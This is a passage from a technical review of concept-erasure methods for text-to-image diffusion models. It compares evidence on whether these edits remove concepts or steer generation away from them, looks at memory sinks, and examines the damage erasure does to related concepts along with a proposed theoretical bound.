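After removal, guidance still pushes every sample for the prompt "a dog" towards dogs, so the replacements should resemble one another and the target concept, whatever the starting noise. After avoidance, the image depends on the starting noise and the unconditional prediction, so the replacements should vary about as much as images from an empty prompt.

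### Tracing a concept as it disappears

Lu and colleagues tested this by stopping each edit at a series of strengths between 0% and 100%. At each strength, they prompted the model with the target's name and generated 25 images per concept. CLIP's image network turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and gives similar images nearby embeddings. They averaged the embeddings in each batch and measured the distance from this average to the average for the unedited model's images. In the workshop paper, they also measured the spread of each batch, the average distance of its embeddings from their own average.

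Lu and colleagues traced four methods. For gradient ascent and Task Vectors, the distance from the original concept rose roughly in a straight line as the edit grew stronger. For ESD-x and ESD-u, it rose and then levelled off, so further strengthening changed the average image very little. The spread stayed small for gradient ascent, grew for Task Vectors, and grew more for both versions of ESD. They conclude that gradient ascent and Task Vectors degrade the concept until it becomes a nearby one, whereas ESD moves the concept's prompt towards the images that an empty prompt produces.

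The CLIP scores, which measure how well the images match the target's name, fit this account fairly well. With the edits at full strength, images from gradient ascent averaged 24.3 with a standard deviation of 2.7, and those from Task Vectors averaged 23.1 with a deviation of 3.0. ESD-x averaged 21.1 with a deviation of 4.1. UCE, which redirected the target to the empty prompt, had the largest deviation, 5.2. A picture without the target scores about 20, so the replacements from gradient ascent and Task Vectors resemble the target a little more and vary less. These deviations also include differences between concepts, and the few pictures in which the erasure failed probably inflate UCE's.

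### What the shape of the curves can show

Edit strength means something different for each method, so half strength for one is not comparable with half strength for another. Full strength was 60 steps of gradient ascent (10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks), 200 steps of ESD at twice the learning rate, or a Task Vectors subtraction with α = 1.75.

The way each method trains could by itself explain the shapes of the curves. ESD pulls the prediction towards a fixed goal with a squared error, so its steps tend to shrink as the prediction gets close, and the images should stop changing whatever the goal is. Gradient ascent has no such goal, and its steps tend to grow. With Task Vectors, the change in the weights is exactly proportional to α. It would therefore not be surprising if ESD's curve levelled off and the other two were steadier, even if all three methods worked by the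 same mechanism. A fairer horizontal axis would be the share of images in which a classifier still recognises the target, because the curves would then compare what each method draws at the same degree of erasure.

On their page for the NeurIPS version, Lu and colleagues stress a different contrast. Gradient ascent and Task Vectors degrade the concept continuously, while ESD-x and ESD-u produce "more abrupt transitions and diverse alternative outputs". ESD's objective does predict an abrupt change. Suppose training has moved the target's prediction a fraction f of the way to its goal in a straight line, and has left the unconditional prediction alone. A sampler with guidance scale w then behaves like the original model with a scale of

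w [1 − f(1 + η)]

With w = 7.5 and η = 1, the effective scale falls to 1 at f = 0.43, to 0 at f = 0.5, and to −7.5 at f = 1. The original model usually still draws the target at a scale of 1 and almost never does at 0, so most of the change happens between f = 0.43 and f = 0.5. At f = 0.5 the prompt gives exactly what an empty prompt would. Beyond that, the sampler steers away from the target, so a finished ESD edit should overshoot the unconditional distribution somewhat.

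However, the simplest version of removal also predicts an abrupt change. In the earlier example of dogs and wolves at w = 1, dogs still make up 82% of the pictures when the edit has made them 100 times rarer, but only 31% at 1,000 times and 4% at 10,000 times. Partway through this change the batch contains both animals, so its spread should rise and then fall as the edit gets stronger.

Gradient ascent showed neither the jump nor the temporary spread. Its images changed together and gradually, as if the edit were distorting them. Removal can still explain this if the model can draw a continuous range of animals between the target and the replacement, because lowering the likelihood around the target would push the images through that range. But a network that was getting worse at drawing the target would produce the same pattern.

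The distance measure also shows how far the images have moved from the original concept, but not in which direction. To show that ESD's images move towards the unconditional distribution, one would measure their distance from a batch made with an empty prompt.

### Memory sinks

In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues call the consistent replacements that follow a destructive edit "memory sinks". In their clearest example, they used gradient ascent to erase English springer spaniels, and the edited model drew a distinctive dog instead. It kept drawing that dog when they searched for text that would bring the springer back or added noise during sampling. They suggest that the sink attracts sampling paths that would otherwise have led to a springer. A different dog is the kind of likely neighbour that removal predicts. However, this was one of the two concepts for which they ran only 10 steps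 of ascent, and such a light edit would leave the model close to where it began in any case.

Lu and colleagues also asked whether the sinks existed before the edit. They took images of a sink from the edited model and used textual inversion in both the original and edited models to find text vectors that reproduced them. They then generated images from both models with the same 100 seeds per concept. The table gives the average distance between those images and the sink in CLIP's embedding space, so a lower number means a closer reproduction.

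| Erased concept | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4.79 | 6.12 |
| Thomas Kinkade (an American painter) | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| English springer | 2.58 | 6.81 |
| Garbage truck | 2.76 | 3.87 |

They call the two columns comparable and conclude that the original model already contained the sinks and probably gave them a high likelihood. The original model did reproduce the sinks, and for three of the four concepts it did so more closely than the edited model. For the springer, the edited model's images were more than twice as far away as the original's. This is odd, because the edited model draws this dog without any search, but it may only mean that textual inversion works badly in a network that ascent has damaged.

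Whether the test shows that a sink was already there depends on how much textual inversion can teach a frozen model. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested this in two ways in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They compared concepts that were well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that probably were not. They also trained two generators of handwritten digits from scratch, one on every digit and one with a digit left out. In both comparisons, textual inversion worked significantly worse for the concept that was rare or absent in the training data. So it cannot easily make a model draw something entirely new to it, and a close reproduction is some evidence that the model could already draw the sink. The learned vector also holds far fewer numbers than the seeds with which Rusanovsky and colleagues partly rebuilt a shuffled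 picture, so it has less capacity to encode the image itself.

But a model may be able to draw something that it is very unlikely to draw. Textual inversion can make a model draw one person's toy because the model has already learned about toys. It could just as easily make a model that has learned about dogs draw an odd-looking dog that the model would almost never draw by itself. The distances also have no natural scale, so a useful baseline would be the distance for an ordinary dog unrelated to the edit. To test likelihood, one would count how often the sink appears when the original model draws dogs without a special vector.

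The later preprint drops the name and describes the same test with the phrase "alternative concept". It also softens the claim that destructive methods "consistently push" the model to a nearby alternative, as the workshop paper put it, to say that they "may still" do so. Lu and colleagues add that tracing can occasionally fail as a probe, because avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

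### Other causes of a uniform replacement

When a method replaces the erased concept with a named substitute, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat", the replacements should vary as much as the original model's cats do. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) contrasts this kind of substitute with a "null" one, which makes the model revert to pictures like its unconditional output. Both redirect the model, but the first gives a narrower range of pictures, so the spread reflects the user's choice of substitute, not whether the concept is still in the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO's replacements matched the target's name less than any other method's, with an average CLIP score of 19.6, and also varied least, with a deviation of 2.3. A substitute closely related to the target should score higher than that. STEREO's uniform results may instead come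 from its substitute prompts, which for parachutes should leave only the sky.

A collapsing model can also produce the same picture repeatedly. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most to the target, and Scissorhands, which resets such weights, drew repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. EraseDiff put a generic figure in the middle of the picture whatever layout the prompt specified. All three passed the nudity test perfectly, but EraseDiff's FID worsened from 17.87 to 73.11. A brick wall is closely related to neither nudity nor bananas, so a consistent replacement is evidence for removal only if other prompts don't produce it too. The models that Lu and colleagues edited by gradient ascent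 still drew other concepts about half the time, so they had not collapsed as completely as EraseDiff's.

Their gradient ascent could have created a sink through guidance. In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues describe ascent as learning from pictures without conditioning on a specific prompt, but their settings pair the 500 training images for each concept with the prompts that produced them. Ascent on such pairs acts directly on the conditional prediction, and the unconditional one changes mainly because it shares the same weights. If ascent shifts the prediction for "English springer" in roughly the same wrong direction for every noisy image, guidance at w = 7.5 would amplify that shift and give every picture the same strange features. The result would look like a memory sink, although an empty prompt might still produce springers as often as before.

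Varied or unrelated replacements are equally hard to interpret without a reference. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) reports that after ESD erased the Eiffel Tower, the prompt for it produced unrelated pictures. In another test, a model edited with ESD produced photorealistic images when the prompt asked for a painting. This fits ESD's reversed guidance better than a simple loss of guidance, because steering away from a painter could plausibly push a picture away from painting altogether. The paper proposes judging replacements against pictures from a model retrained without the concept. Such a model might still draw some tower when asked for the Eiffel Tower, because it would have learned the word "tower" from other captions.

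### Exchanging the two halves of the guidance formula

A more decisive experiment would keep both the original and the edited network in memory and build each sampling step from parts of both. With θ* for the original weights and θ for the edited ones, the two mixtures are

A = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w [ε_θ*(x_t, c) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)]

B = ε_θ*(x_t, ∅) + w [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)]

Mixture A combines the edited model's unconditional prediction with the original guidance, and B does the opposite. The two accounts of erasure make opposite predictions:

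| If the edit works by | Mixture A draws | Mixture B draws |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | the target | the edited model's usual replacement |
| Removal | the edited model's usual replacement | the target |

These predictions hold whether the replacements are uniform or scattered, so a named substitute would not confound the test. The distinctive dog would appear in mixture B if it came from a shift in the guidance, and in mixture A if it came from a change in which dogs are likely.

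The experiment would need several guidance scales, because strong guidance can bring back a target that an edit has made rare but not impossible. Like the probes, it would also need a control for damage. In a model edited to erase churches, for example, both mixtures should still draw a golf ball. For ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention, mixture A should bring back the target. The outcome is hardest to predict for Task Vectors, whose replacements were more varied than gradient ascent's and more uniform than ESD's.

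## Damage to related concepts and the limit on clean removal

An edit that changes what a model draws for "horse" tends to change its donkeys too, because the same weights draw both animals, which have similar legs, coats and surroundings. Captions also link horses to other words, so the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" usually produces a horse without naming one. Part of what the model has learned about horses is therefore attached to words that the edit should leave alone.

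Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured the damage to several kinds of related concepts. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with five methods, prompted for related concepts and used CLIP to check whether the pictures showed them. For objects that look alike, such as tigers after cats were erased, accuracy fell from 85.0% to between 64% and 67% with four of the methods. It fell only to 82.7% with UCE, but UCE still left the target in 41.8% of pictures. Accuracy on artists with a similar style fell further, from 69.0% to 40.3% with ESD and to 27.4% with AdvUnlearn, which searches for prompts that revive the target and trains the model against them. Accuracy also fell with every method for concepts linked mainly by a phrase, such as the moon after the sun was erased.

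### Concepts as overlapping regions

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can reduce this damage below a certain minimum. For each prompt, they take the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network at the 25th of 50 sampling steps and average it over the picture, which gives one point in a high-dimensional space. The points of all prompts that produce a horse make up the region of "horse". The researchers thicken every region by a radius ρ and define the overlap coefficient κ as the fraction of the target concept's thickened region that other concepts' thickened regions also cover.

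Volumes in such a space are intractable to compute, so κ is estimated from samples. Each concept has 50 prompts, which differ from the other concepts' prompts only in one word. Of ten plausible relatives of the target, those whose average point lies close to the target's count as neighbours. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 points that lie within ρ of at least one neighbour's point, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's own points. It is 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles. Castles have six neighbours, including palaces and fortresses, and horses have seven, so the number of neighbours doesn't explain the gap.

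A good edit should be ε-robust and achieve γ-preservation. An edit is ε-robust if, for every prompt, the chance that the picture shows the target is at most ε. It achieves γ-preservation if it changes the layer's output by less than γ on average over prompts for other concepts. Because γ is a distance inside the network, it doesn't directly measure how many pictures the edit spoils.

### The lower bound

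The theorem relates the two quantities:

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

It has two stated assumptions, smoothness and minimum displacement. Smoothness means that if two prompts, or one prompt before and after the edit, give outputs a distance d apart, the chance of drawing any given concept differs by at most L·d. Minimum displacement means that an ε-robust edit moves the output by at least some Δ for every prompt whose original output lay in the target's region.

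For a prompt in the horse region, the model drew a horse before the edit and draws one with probability at most ε afterwards, so by smoothness the prompt's output moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a prompt for another concept has its output in the overlap, that output moves at least as far. When this is true for a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts, their average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L, even if the rest don't move. Perfect erasure and perfect preservation are therefore incompatible whenever κ is above zero.

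At ε = 0.05, the minimum is 0.81 × 0.95/L = 0.77/L for horses and 0.27 × 0.95/L = 0.26/L for castles. If L is the same for both, the minimum for horses is three times that for castles. To estimate L, Wang and colleagues varied prompts in the unedited model, for instance replacing "horse" with "stallion", "pony" or "castle". The change in probability never exceeded 0.174 per unit of distance. With L = 0.174, the minimum is 4.4 units for horses and 1.5 for castles. Six methods that erased horses moved the output for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units.

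### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with these five targets. Direct prompts named the target, and indirect prompts used only words that often appear with it in captions, such as "saddle" and "racetrack". Other prompts named neighbours or unrelated things such as cacti. CLIP assigned each picture one of 65 labels. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of the unedited model's.

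SEOT, one of the gentlest methods, leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for prompts such as "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually generates glasses. The text encoder pads every prompt to 77 vectors, and the padding vectors repeat the meaning of the whole prompt, so blanking out the vector for "glasses" isn't enough. SEOT puts the unwanted word's vector and the padding vectors in a matrix, splits it into singular components and multiplies each singular value σ by e^(−σ). This nearly deletes the strongest components, which carry most of the unwanted meaning. During sampling, it then adjusts the vectors to weaken attention to the unwanted word and preserve attention to the other words.

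The table gives averages over the five targets for some of the methods. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) also does not change the weights and steers away from the target at each sampling step.

| Method | Direct requests erased | Indirect requests that still show the target | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0% | 58.7% | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 |
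| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80 on neighbouring concepts. The closest was TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target and scored 94.2% and 76.4. The damage mostly affected related concepts, since twelve of the thirteen methods scored above 85 on unrelated ones. The exception was STEREO, at 70.8. STEREO's results for the individual targets average 98.5% on direct requests, slightly less than the published 99.8%.

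STEREO's neighbour preservation also fell in the order κ predicts, from 32.0 for castles to 27.6 for cats, 14.7 for horses, 13.8 for bears and 1.8 for dogs. The trend was much weaker for five other targets tested with four methods, where average preservation fell only from 65.0 for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for cars (κ = 0.83).

The table also doesn't show how much of the damage is avoidable. On cats, AdvUnlearn erased more than STEREO on direct requests (100% against 93%), leaked less (0% against 7%) and preserved neighbouring concepts better (72.4 against 27.6). On castles, both methods erased the concept on every direct request, but AdvUnlearn scored 83.1 for preserving neighbours and STEREO scored 32.0. Overlap can't explain these gaps, because κ is the same for both methods.

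On SDXL, a larger model in the Stable Diffusion family, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets. Neighbour preservation again fell as κ rose, as predicted, from 90.9 for cats (κ = 0.65) to 85.0 for castles (0.72) and 77.1 for dogs (0.92). But the cat and castle edits also erased the target in 99% and 91% of direct requests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, no method combined such high erasure and preservation for any target with κ of 0.52 or more.

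On FLUX, ESD's retention scores were only 35.6 to 40.5 for neighbouring concepts but above 95 for unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues could not test the role of κ there, because FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers and their substitute estimate was near 1 even for teapots and aeroplanes. FLUX's text encoder showed no overlap between concepts, so the damage apparently doesn't have to come from how the words are represented.

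### How much the assumptions carry

The proof depends mainly on the minimum-displacement assumption, which applies to every prompt whose output lies in the horse region, including any donkey prompt whose output falls there. Smoothness alone gives a reason for the outputs of horse prompts to move, but not for those of donkey prompts, which weren't images of horses.

Because of smoothness, if one prompt always draws a horse and another never does, their outputs must be at least 1/L apart, or 5.7 units at L = 0.174. The edit has to move the horse prompt by only 0.95/L, or 5.5 units. The regions overlap only after they are thickened by ρ, and the proof extends the displacement to the thickened region "by continuity". But continuity doesn't guarantee that a point some distance away moves equally far. An edit that changes sharply over that distance could move one point and leave the other in place,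 so the theorem limits only edits that don't vary sharply at the scale of ρ.

Existing edits seem only partly selective. When TRUST erased horses, it moved horse prompts by 15.8 units on average, prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1. STEREO moved the prompts for related animals further than the horse prompts.

The step from overlap to average damage is also doubtful. κ is the share of the horse region that other concepts cover, but the proof depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall inside the horse region. Wang and colleagues state the link between the two as an extra regularity assumption. With their 65 labels, horses have seven neighbours among the 64 other concepts. Even if every neighbour prompt fell inside the region and no other prompts did, the share would be 11%, not 81%. The bound is more plausible if γ is an average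 over neighbours only, which the experiments measure.

The smoothness assumption must also hold between the original and edited models. An edit to layers after the chosen one could stop the model drawing horses without changing the chosen layer's output, and then no finite L would satisfy the assumption. Wang and colleagues describe L as an effective constant for the whole network, but they estimated it only by changing prompts in the unedited model.

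The estimates depend heavily on the layer and sampling step. Across six layers, the estimate for castles ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 and for horses from 0.48 to 0.86. At one layer, castles overlap more than cats do (0.39 against 0.36). At the 10th sampling step instead of the 25th, castles score 0.77 and horses 0.80, so the threefold difference in the worked example almost disappears. Wang and colleagues base their claims on the order of the five concepts, which is fairly stable. The rank correlation between the middle layer and any other is at least 0.80.

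Their most precise evidence uses magnitudes as well as the order. If STEREO operated exactly at the bound, κ(1 − ε) divided by the measured movement of neighbours would give the same L for every target, and the values do agree to within 7.8%. But κ comes from the middle layer and the movement from a later one, where castles overlap more than cats. With κ from the later layer too, the implied L ranges from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles, more than a threefold spread. The close agreement therefore depends on combining two layers.

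How far an edit moves neighbouring concepts at one layer is also a poor predictor of how much their images degrade. In the castle edits, ESD moved neighbours farther than STEREO did (128 units versus 76) but preserved them better (83.0 versus 32.0 on neighbour preservation).

### Finer edits

If bluntness causes part of the damage, more selective edits should do better, and several methods from 2026 try this. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) takes the difference between the predictions for the target's prompt and the empty prompt, and trains a small network to split it into four parts according to whether they change with the starting noise and with the text. It pushes away only the part that depends on the text and stays the same across noise, and training stops once that part has moved by 3% of the length of the whole difference. In a test on ten easily recognised object classes,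 the target remained in 9.4% of pictures, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. In the same test, Concept Ablation left the target in 7.2% of pictures and reduced accuracy on the other classes to 82.9%. But few of the classes, which include golf balls and churches, are closely related.

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the key and value matrices only along directions in which the text vectors of preserved concepts have almost no component, so preserved words pass through the edited matrices nearly unchanged. The side effects depend on how much of the difference between the target and its substitute lies in those directions. If only a tenth of its length does, the change to the weights must be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the output for any word missing from the preservation list may change substantially. If none of it does, the edit can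 do nothing. Wei and colleagues report 80% less harmful content than the unedited model, with some loss of image quality.

Style erasure, which Wang and colleagues did not test, also has room for improvement. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces CARE, which accounts for the subspace of retained concepts. When it erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score for the target fell to 23.63, compared with 24.87 for an earlier method, AdaVD. FID for the retained styles improved from 6.84 to 4.80 for Caravaggio and from 2.66 to 2.44 for Monet. Both erasure and preservation improved, so AdaVD was not at a hard limit. However, these scores don't measure leakage through indirect prompts, where the trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe is steepest.

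### Leakage is not the same as avoidance

A method can leak little and badly harm related concepts without removing the target concept. SLD only steers generation away from the concept and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who switches off the steering can generate horses as well as before. Yet it leaks least of the thirteen methods and badly harms related concepts.

Conversely, an edit that makes a concept ten times rarer has partly removed it, but direct and indirect prompts may both produce it if guidance still works. ε-robustness also places little restriction on the unconditional distribution. In the earlier example, the model draws five dogs in 1,000 pictures from an empty prompt, a rate of 0.005, so it would satisfy the definition for that prompt at ε = 0.05 without any edit.

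The bound, if it holds, therefore applies to both models of erasure. An edit that is robust to prompts damages related concepts, whether it redirects every route to the concept or makes the concept unlikely. Removal may do further damage if, as Lu and colleagues suggest, it also distorts the likelihood of similar pictures. But the thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues tested do not include gradient ascent or Task Vectors, Lu and colleagues' clearest examples of removal.

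### Subclasses, compositions and attention

An edit that damages related concepts may still miss some forms of the target. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built prompts from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, with optional sizes, colours and materials, such as "small red wooden car". Each object had 64 versions, giving 5,056 prompts, and they generated four pictures for each prompt. They tested UCE, RECE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and two methods that train small add-on modules, MACE and SPM.

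Erasing a category usually had little effect on its members. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left the rate above 80%. Kitchen and indoor objects had the lowest rates, at 57% to 66%.

When the target was an object, versions of it with added sizes, colours and materials also remained in 23% of pictures with RECE and 34% with SPM. For example, an edit that erased "bird" could leave "red bird" intact. Accuracy on everything outside the target fell from 92% to between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE), and fell most for concepts close to the target. After edits that erased "cup", cups appeared in at most 10% of pictures, but accuracy on wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

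The edits also disturbed how the model assigns properties to objects. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", where the bench was the concept to erase. The second object wrongly took on the first one's property in 35% of pictures before the edits and in 52% to 61% after them. Attention maps show how strongly each part of the picture responds to a word. In these maps, attention for "wooden" moved to the bird once the bench was erased, which may explain why the model drew a wooden bird.

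Less expectedly, the maps showed that attention for the target's own word stayed concentrated when erasure succeeded and was scattered over irrelevant parts of the picture when the target still appeared. In the failed cases, layers that don't receive the text may be completing the object, which would fit avoidance, but the study doesn't test this.

Saha and colleagues found that erasing the 63 variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. After the single joint edit, the models still drew couches. The comparison measures how often the target appears, so it doesn't show how 63 successive edits affect related objects such as chairs.

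### Which relatives should go

These studies define damage differently. Saha and colleagues hold that erasing a concept should also erase everything that falls under it, so they count it as a failure if the model can still generate cars after "vehicle" is erased. Amara and colleagues want erasing cats to remove kittens but leave tigers. Wang and colleagues count kittens among the neighbouring concepts that an edit should preserve.

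This affects their main result, because all five neighbours of "dog" in their test (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers) are dogs. STEREO's score of 1.8 on these means that it almost stopped drawing them, which is what someone who wanted a model without dogs would want. By that standard, ESD, which scored 93.5, would have failed. The same problem affects the estimate of 0.81 for horses, since mares alone give 0.78. Donkeys cover 0.41 of the horse region, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22, so the overlap with animals that are not horses is between 0.41 and 0.81, and the minimum damage could be about half as large.

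For objects, a dictionary can usually settle whether a related concept is a kind of the one being erased. Painters are harder, because their styles can overlap even though one painter is not a kind of another. Amara and colleagues treat painters with a similar style, such as Cézanne, as concepts to keep when Van Gogh is erased. A model retrained without Van Gogh's pictures would also still learn Edvard Munch's style from Munch's own pictures. But someone who wants the model to stop producing anything that passes for a Van Gogh may need to weaken some of what the two painters share.

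The overlap coefficient measures what a model's representations share, not which painter influenced the other, so it can't determine whether erasing Van Gogh should affect Munch but not the reverse. Lu and colleagues suggest avoidance for users who want to spare related styles, and consider finer control beyond current methods.
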